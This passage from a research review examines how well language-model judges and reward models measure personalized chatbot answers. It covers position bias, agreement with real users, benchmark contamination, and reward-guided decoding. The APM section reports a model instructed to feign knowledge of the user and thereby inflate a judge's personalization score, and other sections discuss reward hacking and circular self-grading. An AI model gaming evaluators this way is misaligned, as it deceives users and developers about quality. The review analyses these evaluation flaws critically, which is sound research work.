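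Position bias has the opposite effect. A judge that always picks the first answer gets one of the two orders right on every pair, so it always scores 50%. The true margin therefore depends on how often each judge changed its verdict when the order changed, which the paper doesn't report.

The uncertainty in the gain also depends on how often the two prompts gave different results on the same pair. The table gives the margin of error on a 4.4-point difference.

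| Share of verdicts that only one prompt gets right | Margin with 568 independent verdicts | Margin with 284 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 points | 3.6 points |
| 20% | 3.7 points | 5.2 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 6.4 points |

If the two orders always gave the same result, the gain would be statistically significant only when the two prompts led to different judgments on fewer than about 15% of pairs. They probably differed more often than that, because both scored close to chance on pairs that are hard for judges. The gain may be real, but this test is too small to establish it. Allowing for clustering by user would slightly widen the margins of error.

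The evidence on PRISM is stronger. The 70B judge's best prompt, which included examples but no persona, beat the best baseline by 3.4 points on about 3,100 pairs. The margin of error would be about 2.5 points even if the two scores had come from separate samples with one verdict per pair, and 2.9 if pairs from the same user also had a correlation of 0.05.

Ryan and colleagues also report that accuracy on Chatbot Arena rises by about 0.8 points for each additional past choice, from two choices up to 15. But accuracy at each number of choices is measured only on users with at least that many, and users with 15 choices may simply be easier to predict. PRISM didn't show the same trend, perhaps because extra choices there often come from the same conversation.

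### Stronger judges and public test data

The gains are smaller for most of the other judges Ryan and colleagues tried. The o3 results in the last row come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Judge | Chatbot Arena, without / with SynthesizeMe | PRISM, without / with SynthesizeMe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 60.7 / 63.9% | 56.3 / 57.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.9 / 61.8% | 56.1 / 58.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.2 / 64.6% | 57.0 / 57.8% |
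| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.3 / 66.7% | 56.7 / 58.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.1 / 66.4% | 56.5 / 57.8% |
| o3 | 64.5 / 67.7% | 56.3 / 58.5% |

Across the seven judges in Ryan and colleagues' comparison, including two other Qwen models, the average gain was about one point on each dataset. On Chatbot Arena, SynthesizeMe lowered the accuracy of both Gemini 2.5 models, by ten verdicts out of 568 for Pro and three for Flash. Each result comes from a single run, so neither is good evidence that personas harm strong judges. SynthesizeMe raised o3's score there by about three points.

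Without user information, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Gemini 2.0 Flash by five points on Chatbot Arena but didn't beat it on PRISM. Ryan and colleagues suggest that Google may have tuned the Gemini 2.5 models on Chatbot Arena's publicly available votes. Gemini 2.5 Pro led the site's leaderboard at the time.

A developer could produce this pattern without training on these exact votes. Training on other votes from the site, or adjusting a model to suit the site's visitors, would also teach the model what they tend to like. Full memorization seems unlikely, because a judge that had memorized every vote would score close to 100%. PRISM is also public, and the newer models show no advantage on it.

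Either kind of tuning makes the benchmark less useful for measuring personalization. If the judge has memorized some of the votes, a persona can't help on those pairs and may lead it to a wrong answer. A fair test of a new judge needs choices that users made after its training data ended. Comparing its accuracy on older and newer votes would also show how much the public data had helped.

### Whose examples, and whose reasons?

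Ryan et al. didn't run a user-swap test on their prompts, so some of the gain from examples may have nothing to do with the user. He et al. ran one, and their gain of three to four points suggests that an annotator's own examples carry personal information.

Their study also replaces the model's guesses about a user's reasons with the user's own explanations. After judging pairs of chatbot answers, annotators watched a replay of their session and explained their choices aloud. The researchers separately recorded what each person clicked and for how long. They then gave four older models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, one to eight examples. The table shows average accuracy with three possible labels.

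| Information about the annotator | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past judgments | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past judgments and clicks | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Past judgments and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |

Spoken reasons raised accuracy by two to four points over judgments alone, while the click records lowered it. Collecting the reasons took about five times as long per item as recording clicks. Four examples worked almost as well as eight.

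The hardest items for a personalized judge are those on which an annotator disagreed with the majority, about a fifth of the total. These choices also most distinguish one person from another. The judges tested by He and colleagues predicted the annotator's label on 36% to 37% of them. The paper presents this as evidence of knowledge about individuals, because a model that always predicted the majority's label would score zero on these items. But the judges did only slightly better than random guessing, which would score 33%.

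### Judges released in 2026

The evidence on the newest judges is less direct. *APeB* (2026), a benchmark of shopping agents, tests whether a model can identify the product a real shopper bought. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ranked that product first in 23.8% of cases without the shopper's history and in 24.7% with six earlier records from the same product category. UniSAR, a much smaller trained recommender, improved substantially when given shoppers' histories. Models also did better with a shopper's own history than with a shuffled one, so the records contain useful information that prompted models mostly fail to use.

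Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested Gemini 3.1 Pro using complaints from real conversations. A model rewrote each disputed answer twice, once with the user's complaint and once without it. The researchers selected the cases in which only the rewrite based on the complaint fixed the problem. Gemini then compared the two rewrites without seeing the complaint. It preferred the fixed answer in 34% of cases when a large model had written the rewrites and in 54% when a small model had. Gemini could declare a tie, so 34% isn't necessarily worse than guessing.

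These complaints were supposed to apply to any user, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered out personal ones, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. A judge that can't recognize general complaints from the conversation may do even worse with personal ones. The result is tentative because a language model also decided which rewrites had fixed the problem. On real conversations, its decisions agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

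The GPT-6 judge in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* was sensitive to the order and labels of the answers. It judged each pair four times, once for each combination of order and labels, and chose the same answer all four times in only 54% to 55% of comparisons. When the two answers were otherwise equally attractive, it picked the first one about 56% to 62% of the time. The users were simulated students, so these figures measure how stable the judge's verdicts were, but not how well it would predict a real person's choices.

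## Do language-model judges of personalized answers agree with people?

To test an LLM judge that rates how well a chatbot's new answers suit a user, researchers have people rate the same answers. These people are sometimes the users themselves, but more often they are outsiders guessing what a user would prefer. The results range from 90% agreement between the judge and people to almost no correlation.

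### Personalized answers against generic ones

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) compared five LLM judges with three people hired through Prolific. The three-stage study took its users from WildChat, a public collection of real people's conversations with chatbots.

1. **Extract facts.** Llama 3.3 70B read each user's conversations and listed lasting facts and preferences, such as being a Java developer.
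2. **Select the relevant ones.** The three annotators marked which facts should affect the answer to a new prompt.
3. **Compare answers.** Five models wrote answers using the facts that most annotators had marked. The same annotators and the five models then compared each answer with a generic one, giving a separate rating for each relevant fact. A rating of 1 meant a strong preference for the generic answer and 5 a strong preference for the personalized one.

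The third stage had 80 comparisons and 367 ratings per annotator. People rated the personalized answer the same as or worse than the generic one in 54.6% of cases, and their average rating was 3.18, just above the midpoint of 3. So personalization helped slightly on average, but much less than the judges' ratings suggested.

| Rater | Average rating | Rank correlation with the human average |
|---|---|---|
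| People | 3.18 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |

Llama gave by far the highest ratings, yet its ranking was the closest to the human one. This is possible because adding a point to every rating doesn't change the order. Inflated ratings mislead researchers testing whether personalization beats a generic answer. They matter less when comparing two personalized systems, if the judge inflates both equally. The paper says that proprietary judges did better than open-weight ones, but its table puts Llama, an open-weight model, slightly ahead of Claude.

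A correlation of 0.38 sounds poor, but the annotators' ratings had an average correlation of only 0.325 with each other. If any two people correlate at $r$, a fourth person like them would correlate with the average of the other three at about

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{(1+2r)/3}}$$

With $r = 0.325$, that is 0.44. The margin of error on each judge's correlation is about 0.1, and probably larger because several ratings are of the same answer. The three best judges may therefore be nearly as good as another annotator, while Qwen and Gemma are clearly worse. Zhang and colleagues also trained small reward models on the human ratings, which reached only about 0.3.

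The second stage suggests one reason for the high ratings. Each annotator marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%. One small model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music. A judge that treats most facts as relevant will probably overrate answers that use them.

The models also agreed with each other more than with people. On relevance, the average kappa was 0.60 between two models, 0.43 between two people and 0.30 between a model and a person. So when a second LLM judge agrees with the first, both may be making the same mistake.

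### Credit for naming the user's traits

A chatbot can make an answer look personal by opening with "Given your interest in machine learning" and then giving the same answer it would give anyone. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to identify the answers that explicitly mentioned a user's traits, then compared the ratings of those answers with the ratings of the others.

People rated the explicit answers about the same as the others, with a difference of 0.03 points. Several open-weight judges rated the explicit answers higher. GPT-5.4 rated them 0.07 points lower, close to the human result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 erred in the opposite direction from the open-weight judges, rating them 0.39 points lower.

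Models that mentioned traits more often in their own answers also tended to reward such mentions more as judges, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Claude mentioned traits in only 5% of its answers, the lowest rate of the five models. The paper gives a p-value of 0.04, but ten of the 120 possible orderings of five models give a correlation at least this strong in either direction, which makes the p-value 0.08. The pattern is plausible, and if it holds, a developer who uses the same model to write and judge answers could mistake its habit of mentioning traits for good personalization.

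### Researchers rating their own results

The three annotators in that study rated answers on behalf of strangers. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) asked the users themselves. They built MyScholarQA, a research assistant that writes a profile of a researcher from papers the researcher has chosen. When the researcher asks a question, MyScholarQA suggests actions for tailoring its report, such as adding a section on metrics, and then writes the report.

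They first tested the tool without real users, by simulating researchers from published papers and having an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, score the results. The tool did well. For example, the judge found 97% of the statements in its best profiles consistent with the papers they cited.

Then 21 computer scientists used the tool in 90-minute interviews, each bringing five papers and three questions. They were satisfied with 73% of the profile statements, the suggested actions and the ways the reports carried out those actions. From their complaints, Balepur and colleagues identified nine common faults that the earlier tests had missed.

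| Output | Fault | Share of complaints about that output |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Terms or details that don't fit the user's field | 28% |
| Profile | A claim about all the user's work that holds for only some of it | 18% |
| Profile | A convention of the field presented as a personal trait | 13% |
| Profile | A false contrast ("You are X, not Y") | 12% |
| Action | Too narrow | 44% |
| Action | Too far from the question | 24% |
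| Report | Too vague | 38% |
| Report | Wrong style or format | 25% |
| Report | Part of the action ignored | 23% |

Some of these faults are similar to things the first tests measured. For instance, the judge had checked whether reports followed the chosen actions and whether actions contradicted the question. So the tests sometimes covered the right subject but didn't detect what bothered users.

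In an earlier trial, five researchers liked the personalized and the generic actions about equally often, roughly 60% of the time. By contrast, the LLM judge picked the personalized actions in 91% to 95% of comparisons on the simulated users. The judge had the user's profile and checked which actions fitted it, but an action can fit a profile without being useful.

### Four judges and a two-thirds baseline

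Balepur and colleagues then tested whether LLM judges could predict the users' complaints. For each fault, they paired every output that a user had disliked for that reason with two that the same user had liked, one chosen at random and the other the most similar in style to the disliked output. The judges were given the same context as the user, along with a definition of the fault and six examples.

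Always guessing "liked" is right two thirds of the time on this test, and none of the four judges did significantly better on any fault. Giving them fewer examples or leaving out the definition didn't help.

The judges may still have had some ability to detect what users disliked. Suppose a judge flags 60% of the disliked outputs and 30% of the liked ones. It flags disliked outputs twice as often, so it can partly tell the two apart. But because liked outputs are twice as common as disliked ones, its accuracy is (60 + 70 + 70)/3, or 67%, the same as always guessing "liked". Reporting the two flagging rates separately would have been more informative than accuracy alone.

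The test was also small. The percentages in the table of faults are consistent with 18 disliked outputs for the rarest fault and 43 for the most common, or roughly 54 and 129 test items. With 54 items, a judge would need to score about 80% to beat the baseline significantly, even before the researchers' correction for multiple tests. The results rule out a judge that could replace the users, but not one that could help find bad outputs.

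Few personalization studies ask real users to rate outputs. Balepur and colleagues searched the 2025 proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language technology, for titles containing "personalization" or "personalized", and found 31 papers with a new method or evaluation. According to their appendix, 14 relied mainly on synthetic data and 18 used LLM judges, but only 10 of those 18 checked whether the judge was reliable. Their introduction instead counts 18 papers with synthetic users and 17 with LLM judges. Both sections report that only two of the 31 papers ran studies in which real users rated outputs made for them.

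### High scores for pretending to know the user

Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, showed how easily a model can fool a judge of personalization. They told Qwen3.5-27B to answer 100 prompts as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. The judge, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, rated the answers for overall quality and for personalization. It rated personalization first with no user information, then with a random list of user attributes, then with a written persona.

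| Model and instruction | Quality | No user information | Attribute list | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, no instruction | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, pretend to know the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, be warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, no instruction | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 | 0.68 |

Pretending to know the user raised the score by 369% when the judge had no information about the user, from 1.90 to 8.89. That judge had no way of telling real familiarity from fake, so its mistake is understandable. With the attribute list, the increase was only 12.5%. With the persona it was 120%, but the score was still very low. (The paper describes the scale as 1 to 10, although some persona scores are below 1.)

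General quality is a bigger problem for a judge that does have a profile. When the judge had the attribute list, the 27B model scored 1.46 points higher than the 0.8B model, even though neither model knew anything about the user. That is more than twice the 0.61 points gained by pretending. A developer who replaced a small model with a larger one could see the personalization score rise even if the system adapted to people no better than before.

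### Canceling the judge's bias

Spohn and colleagues designed their benchmark, Arbitrary Preference Mapping, so that a system can't gain from such biases. They simulate users whose writing style hints at what they want, but the link between style and preference is random and hidden. Users who write enthusiastically might want persuasive answers in one run and answers that avoid persuasion in another.

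Suppose a judge scores answers for persuasiveness. In half the runs, a user named Ana likes persuasive answers, so the score counts in the answer's favor. In the other half she dislikes them, so the score counts against it. A generic answer that scores 7 earns +7 in half the runs and −7 in the other half, an average of zero. The average would still be zero if a biased judge gave it a 9. A personalized system can learn which preference Ana has in each run. If its answers score 8 when she likes persuasion and 3 when she doesn't, it averages (8 − 3)/2, or +2.5.

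The general version has ten user attributes and ten response principles. Let $a_i$ be +1 if a user has attribute $i$, −1 if they have the opposite, and 0 if it doesn't apply. Let $C_{ji}$ be the random effect of attribute $i$ on the user's liking for principle $j$, and $J_j(y)$ the judge's score for how well answer $y$ follows that principle. The answer's total score is

$$r(y) = \sum_{j,i} C_{ji}\,a_i\,J_j(y)$$

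An unpersonalized system writes the same answer, $y_0$, whatever the user's history. The theorem states that its expected score is zero for any judge if two conditions hold: every $C_{ji}$ averages zero, and the $C_{ji}$ are independent of the user's attributes, the prompt and the answer. The proof takes one line. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, and the expectation of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expectations, so

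$$\mathbb{E}[r(y_0)] = \sum_{j,i} \mathbb{E}[C_{ji}]\;\mathbb{E}[a_i\,J_j(y_0)] = \sum_{j,i} 0 \cdot \mathbb{E}[a_i\,J_j(y_0)] = 0$$

The judge's bias affects only the second factor, which the first factor multiplies by zero.

A second theorem shows that one unpersonalized system beats another exactly 50% of the time, counting ties as half a win, if a user's set of preferences is just as likely as its exact opposite. This is a stronger condition than an average preference of zero, which isn't enough. For example, a preference that is +2 a third of the time and −1 otherwise averages zero, but the system that scores higher on that principle would win only a third of the comparisons.

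To check the idea, Spohn and colleagues used the ten principles to rescore the answers from the pretending experiment, reversing each score with probability one half. All four sets of answers scored between 5.40 and 5.52, close to the expected 5.5, so pretending to know the user no longer helped.

On the full benchmark, the best method used a classifier to guess a user's strongest preference from their past messages and told the chatbot to follow it. With Qwen3.5-27B, this beat the unpersonalized version for 64% of users, excluding ties. Supplying the true preference instead of a guess raised the figure to 74%. It wasn't higher partly because some prompts, such as short factual questions, leave little room for style.

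### What the remedy gives up

The benchmark doesn't measure whether real people like the answers. A language model wrote the simulated users' messages by rewording existing prompts, and a random number generator set the users' preferences. The theorem guarantees a fair baseline for unpersonalized systems, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge is accurate. If the judge can't recognize a persuasive answer, a system that adapts well will also score close to zero.

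Assigning preferences at random also removes patterns that may hold among real people. If people who write casually usually like casual answers, a chatbot should use that fact, but doing so would not improve its score on the benchmark. Spohn and colleagues remove these patterns deliberately so that a system can't score well by relying on stereotypes. The benchmark therefore tests whether a system can learn an arbitrary preference from evidence, which is only part of what a good personalized chatbot does.

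The benchmark also covers only style, and the researchers have to choose the principles in advance. It can test whether Ana gets short answers, but not whether the advice is right for a cotton shirt and a hotel sink.

### The 90% agreement on URS Bench

The best result for LLM judges comes from Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026), in *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*. They wrote profiles of real people from their posts on the social network Bluesky and used the profiles to train chatbots. They tested the chatbots on URS Bench, a collection of real users' questions, and had gpt-oss-120b rate how well each answer suited a given profile.

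Nine computer science graduate students compared pairs of answers to the same question and chose the one that was "more personalized and useful" for the profile. The language-model judge agreed with the students' majority choice 90.14% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80.

The paper reports 419 judgments, but 90.14% of 419 isn't a whole number. The percentage matches 128 out of 142, which would mean about three students per pair. The margin of error would then be about five percentage points rather than three. Even the low end of that range, 85%, is far better than the judges did in the other studies.

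Li and colleagues also had a second judge, Qwen3-235B, rescore the answers. It ranked the chatbots in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.945. This shows that the ranking doesn't depend on one judge, but it is weak evidence that the judges agree with people, since language models can agree with each other more than they agree with humans.

### Do third-person labels explain the difference?

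The students judged answers on behalf of the person in a profile. The questions in URS Bench came from one group of people and the profiles from another, so nobody could judge an answer to their own question that was personalized to their own profile. The students and the language-model judge read the same profile and looked for an answer that matched it, which makes it easier for them to agree.

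A user's reaction can depend on things that no profile contains. In the MyScholarQA interviews, roughly one in seven complaints about actions came from users who doubted that the tool could carry them out. One in twelve complaints about profiles concerned statements that were true but unimportant to the user. An outsider and an LLM judge would both miss these problems, so they would agree with each other but not with the user.

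The MyScholarQA study has both kinds of label and shows the same pattern. When Balepur and colleagues developed their first tests, one of them labeled examples without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the judge agreed on 82% to 97% of the yes-or-no questions. The judges couldn't beat the baseline at predicting users' own satisfaction. But the questions also differed, since anyone can check whether a statement contradicts a paper, while only the user knows whether it is satisfactory. The researchers also revised their prompts when agreement with their colleague's labels was low, which they couldn't do with the users.

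Zhang and colleagues also used third-person labels and found much lower agreement, so such labels can't be the whole explanation. Their annotators had never met the WildChat users, and those users hadn't asked the questions, which came from a separate dataset. Zhang and colleagues say that ideally the user should be the judge.

The two studies report different measures, but their results still differ after converting one measure to the other. If ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.38 means that the judge and the annotators put about 63% of pairs of ratings in the same order. The average of three annotators who often disagree is itself unreliable, so even a perfect judge in that study would match their order on only about 78% of pairs and could not reach 90%.

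The URS Bench pairs must have been easier for people to judge. If three students vote on each pair and make independent mistakes, each must be right about 81% of the time for their majority to match a perfect judge in 90% of cases. The pairs were probably easier partly because the answers came from two small models before and after training. The judge's average score for one of them, Qwen3-8B, rose from 5.6 to 7.3 with training, so many pairs probably had an obvious winner. Zhang and colleagues instead compared personalized and generic answers from models that were mostly larger and newer.

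The wording of the question probably mattered as well. The students had to say which answer was more personalized, and an answer that mentions the user's interests usually is. One training example in Li and colleagues' paper suggests names for an orange cat to an intensive-care doctor, and the first is "Cortisol". A trained model in the same paper framed its answer to a question about hazardous incidents around the user's interest in *Barbie*. People might well call such answers more personalized without preferring them. The annotators in the WildChat study said which answer they preferred, so they could reject personalization that added nothing.

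Third-person labels therefore explain at most part of the difference, but they make the 90% agreement weaker evidence that the judge can predict what the user prefers. In Dong and colleagues' test on survey questions, outsiders predicted a user's choice 63% of the time. A judge that agrees with such outsiders 90% of the time could be right about the user only 60% of the time, assuming there are two options and the judge's disagreements with the outsiders are unrelated to the outsiders' mistakes.

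First-person labels have errors too. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared outsiders' readings of the emotions in people's posts with the writers' own labels. Some of the writers' labels looked wrong, but outsiders couldn't verify them. If a MyScholarQA user clicked carelessly, even an accurate judge would score poorly against that user's labels.

A study to separate these explanations would need the user, some outsiders and the judge to answer the same question about the same outputs. Balepur and colleagues already have the users' ratings, so they would only need to show the outputs to other computer scientists and ask them to judge whether the user was satisfied. If the outsiders did no better than the LLM judges, the problem would be missing information about the user rather than a weakness of language models.

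## Does higher accuracy lead to better answers for the user?

If one reward model predicts 70% of Ana's choices and another predicts 65%, the first should help a chatbot write answers that she likes better. Two studies have tested this, though neither asked the users to judge the answers. Rezk and colleagues found almost no sign of it, while *Personalized RewardBench* reports that higher accuracy on its benchmark does go with better answers.

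### Three ways to use a reward model

In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot writes N answers to a prompt and the user sees only the one with the highest reward. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, estimate how much the user will like that answer on average:

$$U(N) \approx \mu + \rho\,\sigma\,c\sqrt{\ln N}$$

Here $\mu$ is how much the user likes the chatbot's answers on average, $\sigma$ is how much that varies from answer to answer, and $c$ is a constant. The reward model affects the result only through $\rho$, the correlation between its scores and the user's true liking. A perfect reward model has a $\rho$ of 1, and any other model achieves a fraction $\rho$ of the perfect model's gain. If scores and liking follow a bell curve, a reward model that orders 60% of the candidate pairs correctly achieves 31% of that gain, and one that orders 70% correctly achieves 59%.

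So accuracy helps, but it has to be accuracy at comparing one chatbot's answers to the same prompt. Those answers are usually more alike than the answers in a test set drawn from several chatbots. Zhang and He had a chatbot write titles for research papers and measured true preference by how many words a title shared with the author's real one. For the average user, their global reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.24 with this measure. But when they compared only the candidate titles for the same prompt, the correlation was negative for 46% of prompts, and the model's picks were no better than random ones. They call the negative cases "reward hacking", but scores unrelated to quality would also give a negative correlation about half the time, so the model's scores may have been no better than chance at ranking these titles.

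Two reward models with the same correlation can differ in how much they improve the answers. On news headlines, two versions of a personalized reward model both had an overall correlation of 0.92, but the headlines they picked from 30 candidates had overlap scores of 0.156 and 0.179. The higher-scoring version had extra training in ranking the best candidates, and best-of-N selection depends mostly on how those are ranked.

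Reward-guided decoding uses the reward model while the chatbot is still writing. At each step the chatbot proposes several possible next words (strictly tokens, which can be parts of words). Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, give the score of a candidate word $w$ as

$$\log \pi(w \mid x, y) + \beta\,V(x, yw)$$

where $\pi$ is the chatbot's own probability for the word after prompt $x$ and the text so far, $y$. $V$ is the reward for the text with the new word added, and $\beta$ sets how much the reward counts.

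However, $V$ has to score unfinished answers, and *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained only on finished answers may give unfinished ones arbitrary scores. For example, a reward model may have learned that Ana likes short answers. Every answer is short after three words, so the model can't distinguish the start of a one-sentence answer from the start of a six-step one.

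Training on unfinished answers also raises the question of how to score an opening that could end well or badly. In an example from Rashid and colleagues, one opening leads equally often to an answer worth 6 and an answer worth −6, while another always leads to an answer worth 4. A reward model that averages over the endings gives the second opening a higher score, which rules out the best answer. They propose scoring each opening by its best possible ending, which works only if the later steps reliably find that ending.

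Developers can also use the reward model to train the chatbot. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a chatbot more slowly than a very inaccurate one. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, but the speed of training also depends on how far apart the scores are. If the chatbot's likely answers all get nearly the same reward, training is slow. The minimum time to reach a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the variance in reward, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes that minimum ten times longer. A reward model can also give widely spaced scores to one chatbot's answers and nearly equal scores to another's, so the best reward model may differ between chatbots.

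### Policy accuracy in the "Selection Crisis" study

Rezk and colleagues studied only reward-guided decoding because they consider training a chatbot for every user too expensive and generating N answers each time too slow. They used the Reddit summaries (31 new users), PRISM (139) and their own dataset, Pref-LaMP (126). Their reward models had at most half a billion parameters, and the chatbots had 135 million to 7 billion.

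Policy accuracy has the same formula as pairwise accuracy, but it replaces the reward with the score that guides decoding. That score combines the reward with the chatbot's own probabilities. The chatbot doesn't write anything in this test.

The table shows some of the results on the Reddit summaries. GenARM is a reward model designed to score each next word.

| Method | Reward-model accuracy | Policy accuracy, 135M chatbot | Policy accuracy, 1.7B chatbot |
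|---|---|---|---|
| *LoRe* | 82.6% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| Small network per user, averaged for new users | 77.8% | 52.9% | 52.9% |
| Global reward model | 73.7% | 58.8% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 59.8% | 60.7% |
| GenARM | 53.7% | 53.1% | 62.6% |
| Chatbot's own probabilities, no reward | – | 62.0% | 64.6% |

Rezk and colleagues compared the two accuracies using Kendall's tau, the share of method pairs that both measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.31 with the smallest chatbot and 0.08 and 0.09 with the larger ones. Calculating tau from the eight methods' average scores gives 0.21, −0.14 and −0.14 instead, so Rezk and colleagues probably counted every training run separately. With only eight methods, tau would have to reach about 0.64 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link is still possible.

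For seven of the eight methods, adding the reward to the chatbot's own probabilities gave a worse score than using the probabilities alone. Some of these reward models were more than 75% accurate on finished answers, yet the combined score was close to chance. This could be because their scores for unfinished answers were unreliable. *LoRe* was the exception, improving the score by 16 to 20 points.

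On PRISM, tau was between 0.17 and 0.29. Rezk and colleagues emphasize that VPL beat the global model on policy accuracy despite being almost ten points less accurate as a reward model. But VPL was ahead only with the two smaller chatbots, and fell slightly behind with the 3B and 7B ones. Its largest lead was 1.9 points, which is fewer than three pairs if the test had 139 pairs.

### Pref-LaMP

Pref-LaMP tests what the chatbot writes. It consists of researchers' abstracts and the titles they gave their papers. In each pair, the preferred answer is the real title, and the rejected answer is the title of a similar paper by someone else. The chatbot writes its own title for an abstract, and ROUGE-1 scores that title's word overlap with the real one from 0 to 100.

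| Method | Reward-model accuracy | ROUGE-1 with 0.5B / 1.5B / 3B / 7B chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Global reward model | 85.0% | 41.4 / 45.5 / 45.1 / 46.0 |
| Small network per user, averaged | 67.3% | 41.4 / 45.5 / 45.2 / 45.9 |
| *LoRe* | 65.6% | 41.4 / 45.5 / 45.1 / 46.0 |
| Global reward model, averaged over all words | 84.7% | 31.4 / 32.8 / 36.4 / 38.9 |
| No reward model | – | 40.3 / 43.8 / 44.9 / 45.5 |
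| Similar examples in the prompt | – | 40.0 / 44.0 / 46.8 / 48.9 |

The global reward model was almost 20 points more accurate than *LoRe*, but the two produced titles equally close to the real ones. Rezk and colleagues conclude that accuracy doesn't predict the quality of the text. Across all methods, the rank correlation (tau) between reward-model accuracy and ROUGE-1 was slightly negative at every size, from −0.11 to −0.15.

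One problem with this conclusion is that accuracy on Pref-LaMP depends little on the user's taste. The rejected title belongs to a different paper, so a global model can identify the real title by checking which one fits the abstract.

The other possibility is that the reward barely influenced the writing. At every chatbot size, three different reward models gave ROUGE-1 scores within 0.05 points of each other. *LoRe*'s accuracy varied by about eight points between training runs, while its ROUGE-1 score varied by 0.03. If the reward rarely changed which word the chatbot chose, a more accurate reward model couldn't have helped. The small gain over unguided text would then come from some other difference in the decoding procedure. Running the same procedure with random rewards would test this. Where the reward clearly changed the text, as with the version averaged over all words, it made the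 titles much worse.

Putting examples in the prompt worked better with the larger chatbots. The best version retrieved earlier abstracts similar to the new one and showed the chatbot their titles. It beat the best reward-guided method by 1.7 points with the 3B chatbot and 2.9 points with the 7B one, less than the 3 to 5 points stated in the paper's summary. It did worse than the reward-guided method with the two smaller chatbots. Examples may help by showing what academic titles look like rather than what this researcher likes. The study didn't test titles from another researcher, which would help separate the two explanations.

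### A reward model that grades its own choices

Many studies report a win rate, the share of prompts on which the new method's answer beats the original chatbot's. Rezk and colleagues calculated win rates using each method's own reward model as the judge, to show how misleading that choice of judge is. The global reward model's win rate was 99.9% with all four chatbots. *LoRe*'s was about 74%, although its titles were just as close to the real titles as the global model's were. GenARM won at least 99.8% of comparisons, but its ROUGE-1 score was lower than the unguided chatbot's at three of the four chatbot sizes.

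A high win rate of this kind is almost guaranteed, because the method selects text for a high reward and then counts a high reward as success. Even a reward model that gave every answer a fixed random score would do well. If the method picks the highest-scoring of 16 answers and compares it with a 17th, the pick wins unless the 17th has the highest score of all, so the win rate is 16/17, or about 94%.

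Using a different language model as the judge removes this circularity but not the biases of language models. In the P-GenRM study, Zhang and colleagues trained chatbots and had three other language models, rather than the users, grade them.

### Does overlap with the real title measure preference?

ROUGE avoids self-grading because a person wrote the reference title, but it counts only matches with that one title, even when others would be as good. Suppose the real title is "Removing Red Wine Stains from Cotton". The alternative "Getting Red Wine out of Cotton Shirts" shares three words with it and scores 46. "Removing Cotton Stains from Red Wine" is nonsense, but it scores 100 because it contains the same words as the real title. ROUGE-L, which accounts for word order, would lower the nonsense title's score but leave the sensible one at 46.

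The title someone wrote also isn't necessarily the one they would choose from a list. Authors often settle for the first acceptable title, and a researcher might well prefer the chatbot's suggestion. The problem is worse for longer answers, because most people ask a chatbot for things they couldn't or wouldn't write themselves.

Zhang and He compared overlap with the judgments of a GPT model that had access to the user's past headlines, and found a correlation of only 0.10. On average, the model ranked the user's real headline 12.7th out of 30, compared with 15.5th for random ranking. They conclude that general language models can't recognize a user's style. The result is equally consistent with overlap being a poor measure of a good headline, and only the users could say which explanation is right.

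Their best reward model recovered between 51% and 84% of the gain that a perfect selector would achieve, depending on the task. The test prompts were new, so the model predicted well on prompts it had not seen. But they trained it to predict ROUGE, a measure of text overlap, and then used ROUGE to grade its choices, so the result shows only that predicting overlap more accurately helps select answers with more overlap.

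### The opposing claim

*Personalized RewardBench* tests whether a reward model's accuracy on its benchmark predicts how useful the model is. Six off-the-shelf reward models each picked the best of 16 answers by a small chatbot, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Each was also used to train that chatbot with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A larger language model then graded the answers by how well they met each user's rubric, the list of points the user wants covered. Before selection or training, the chatbot's average grade was 0.136.

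| Reward model | Accuracy on the benchmark | Grade, best of 16 | Grade, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.189 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
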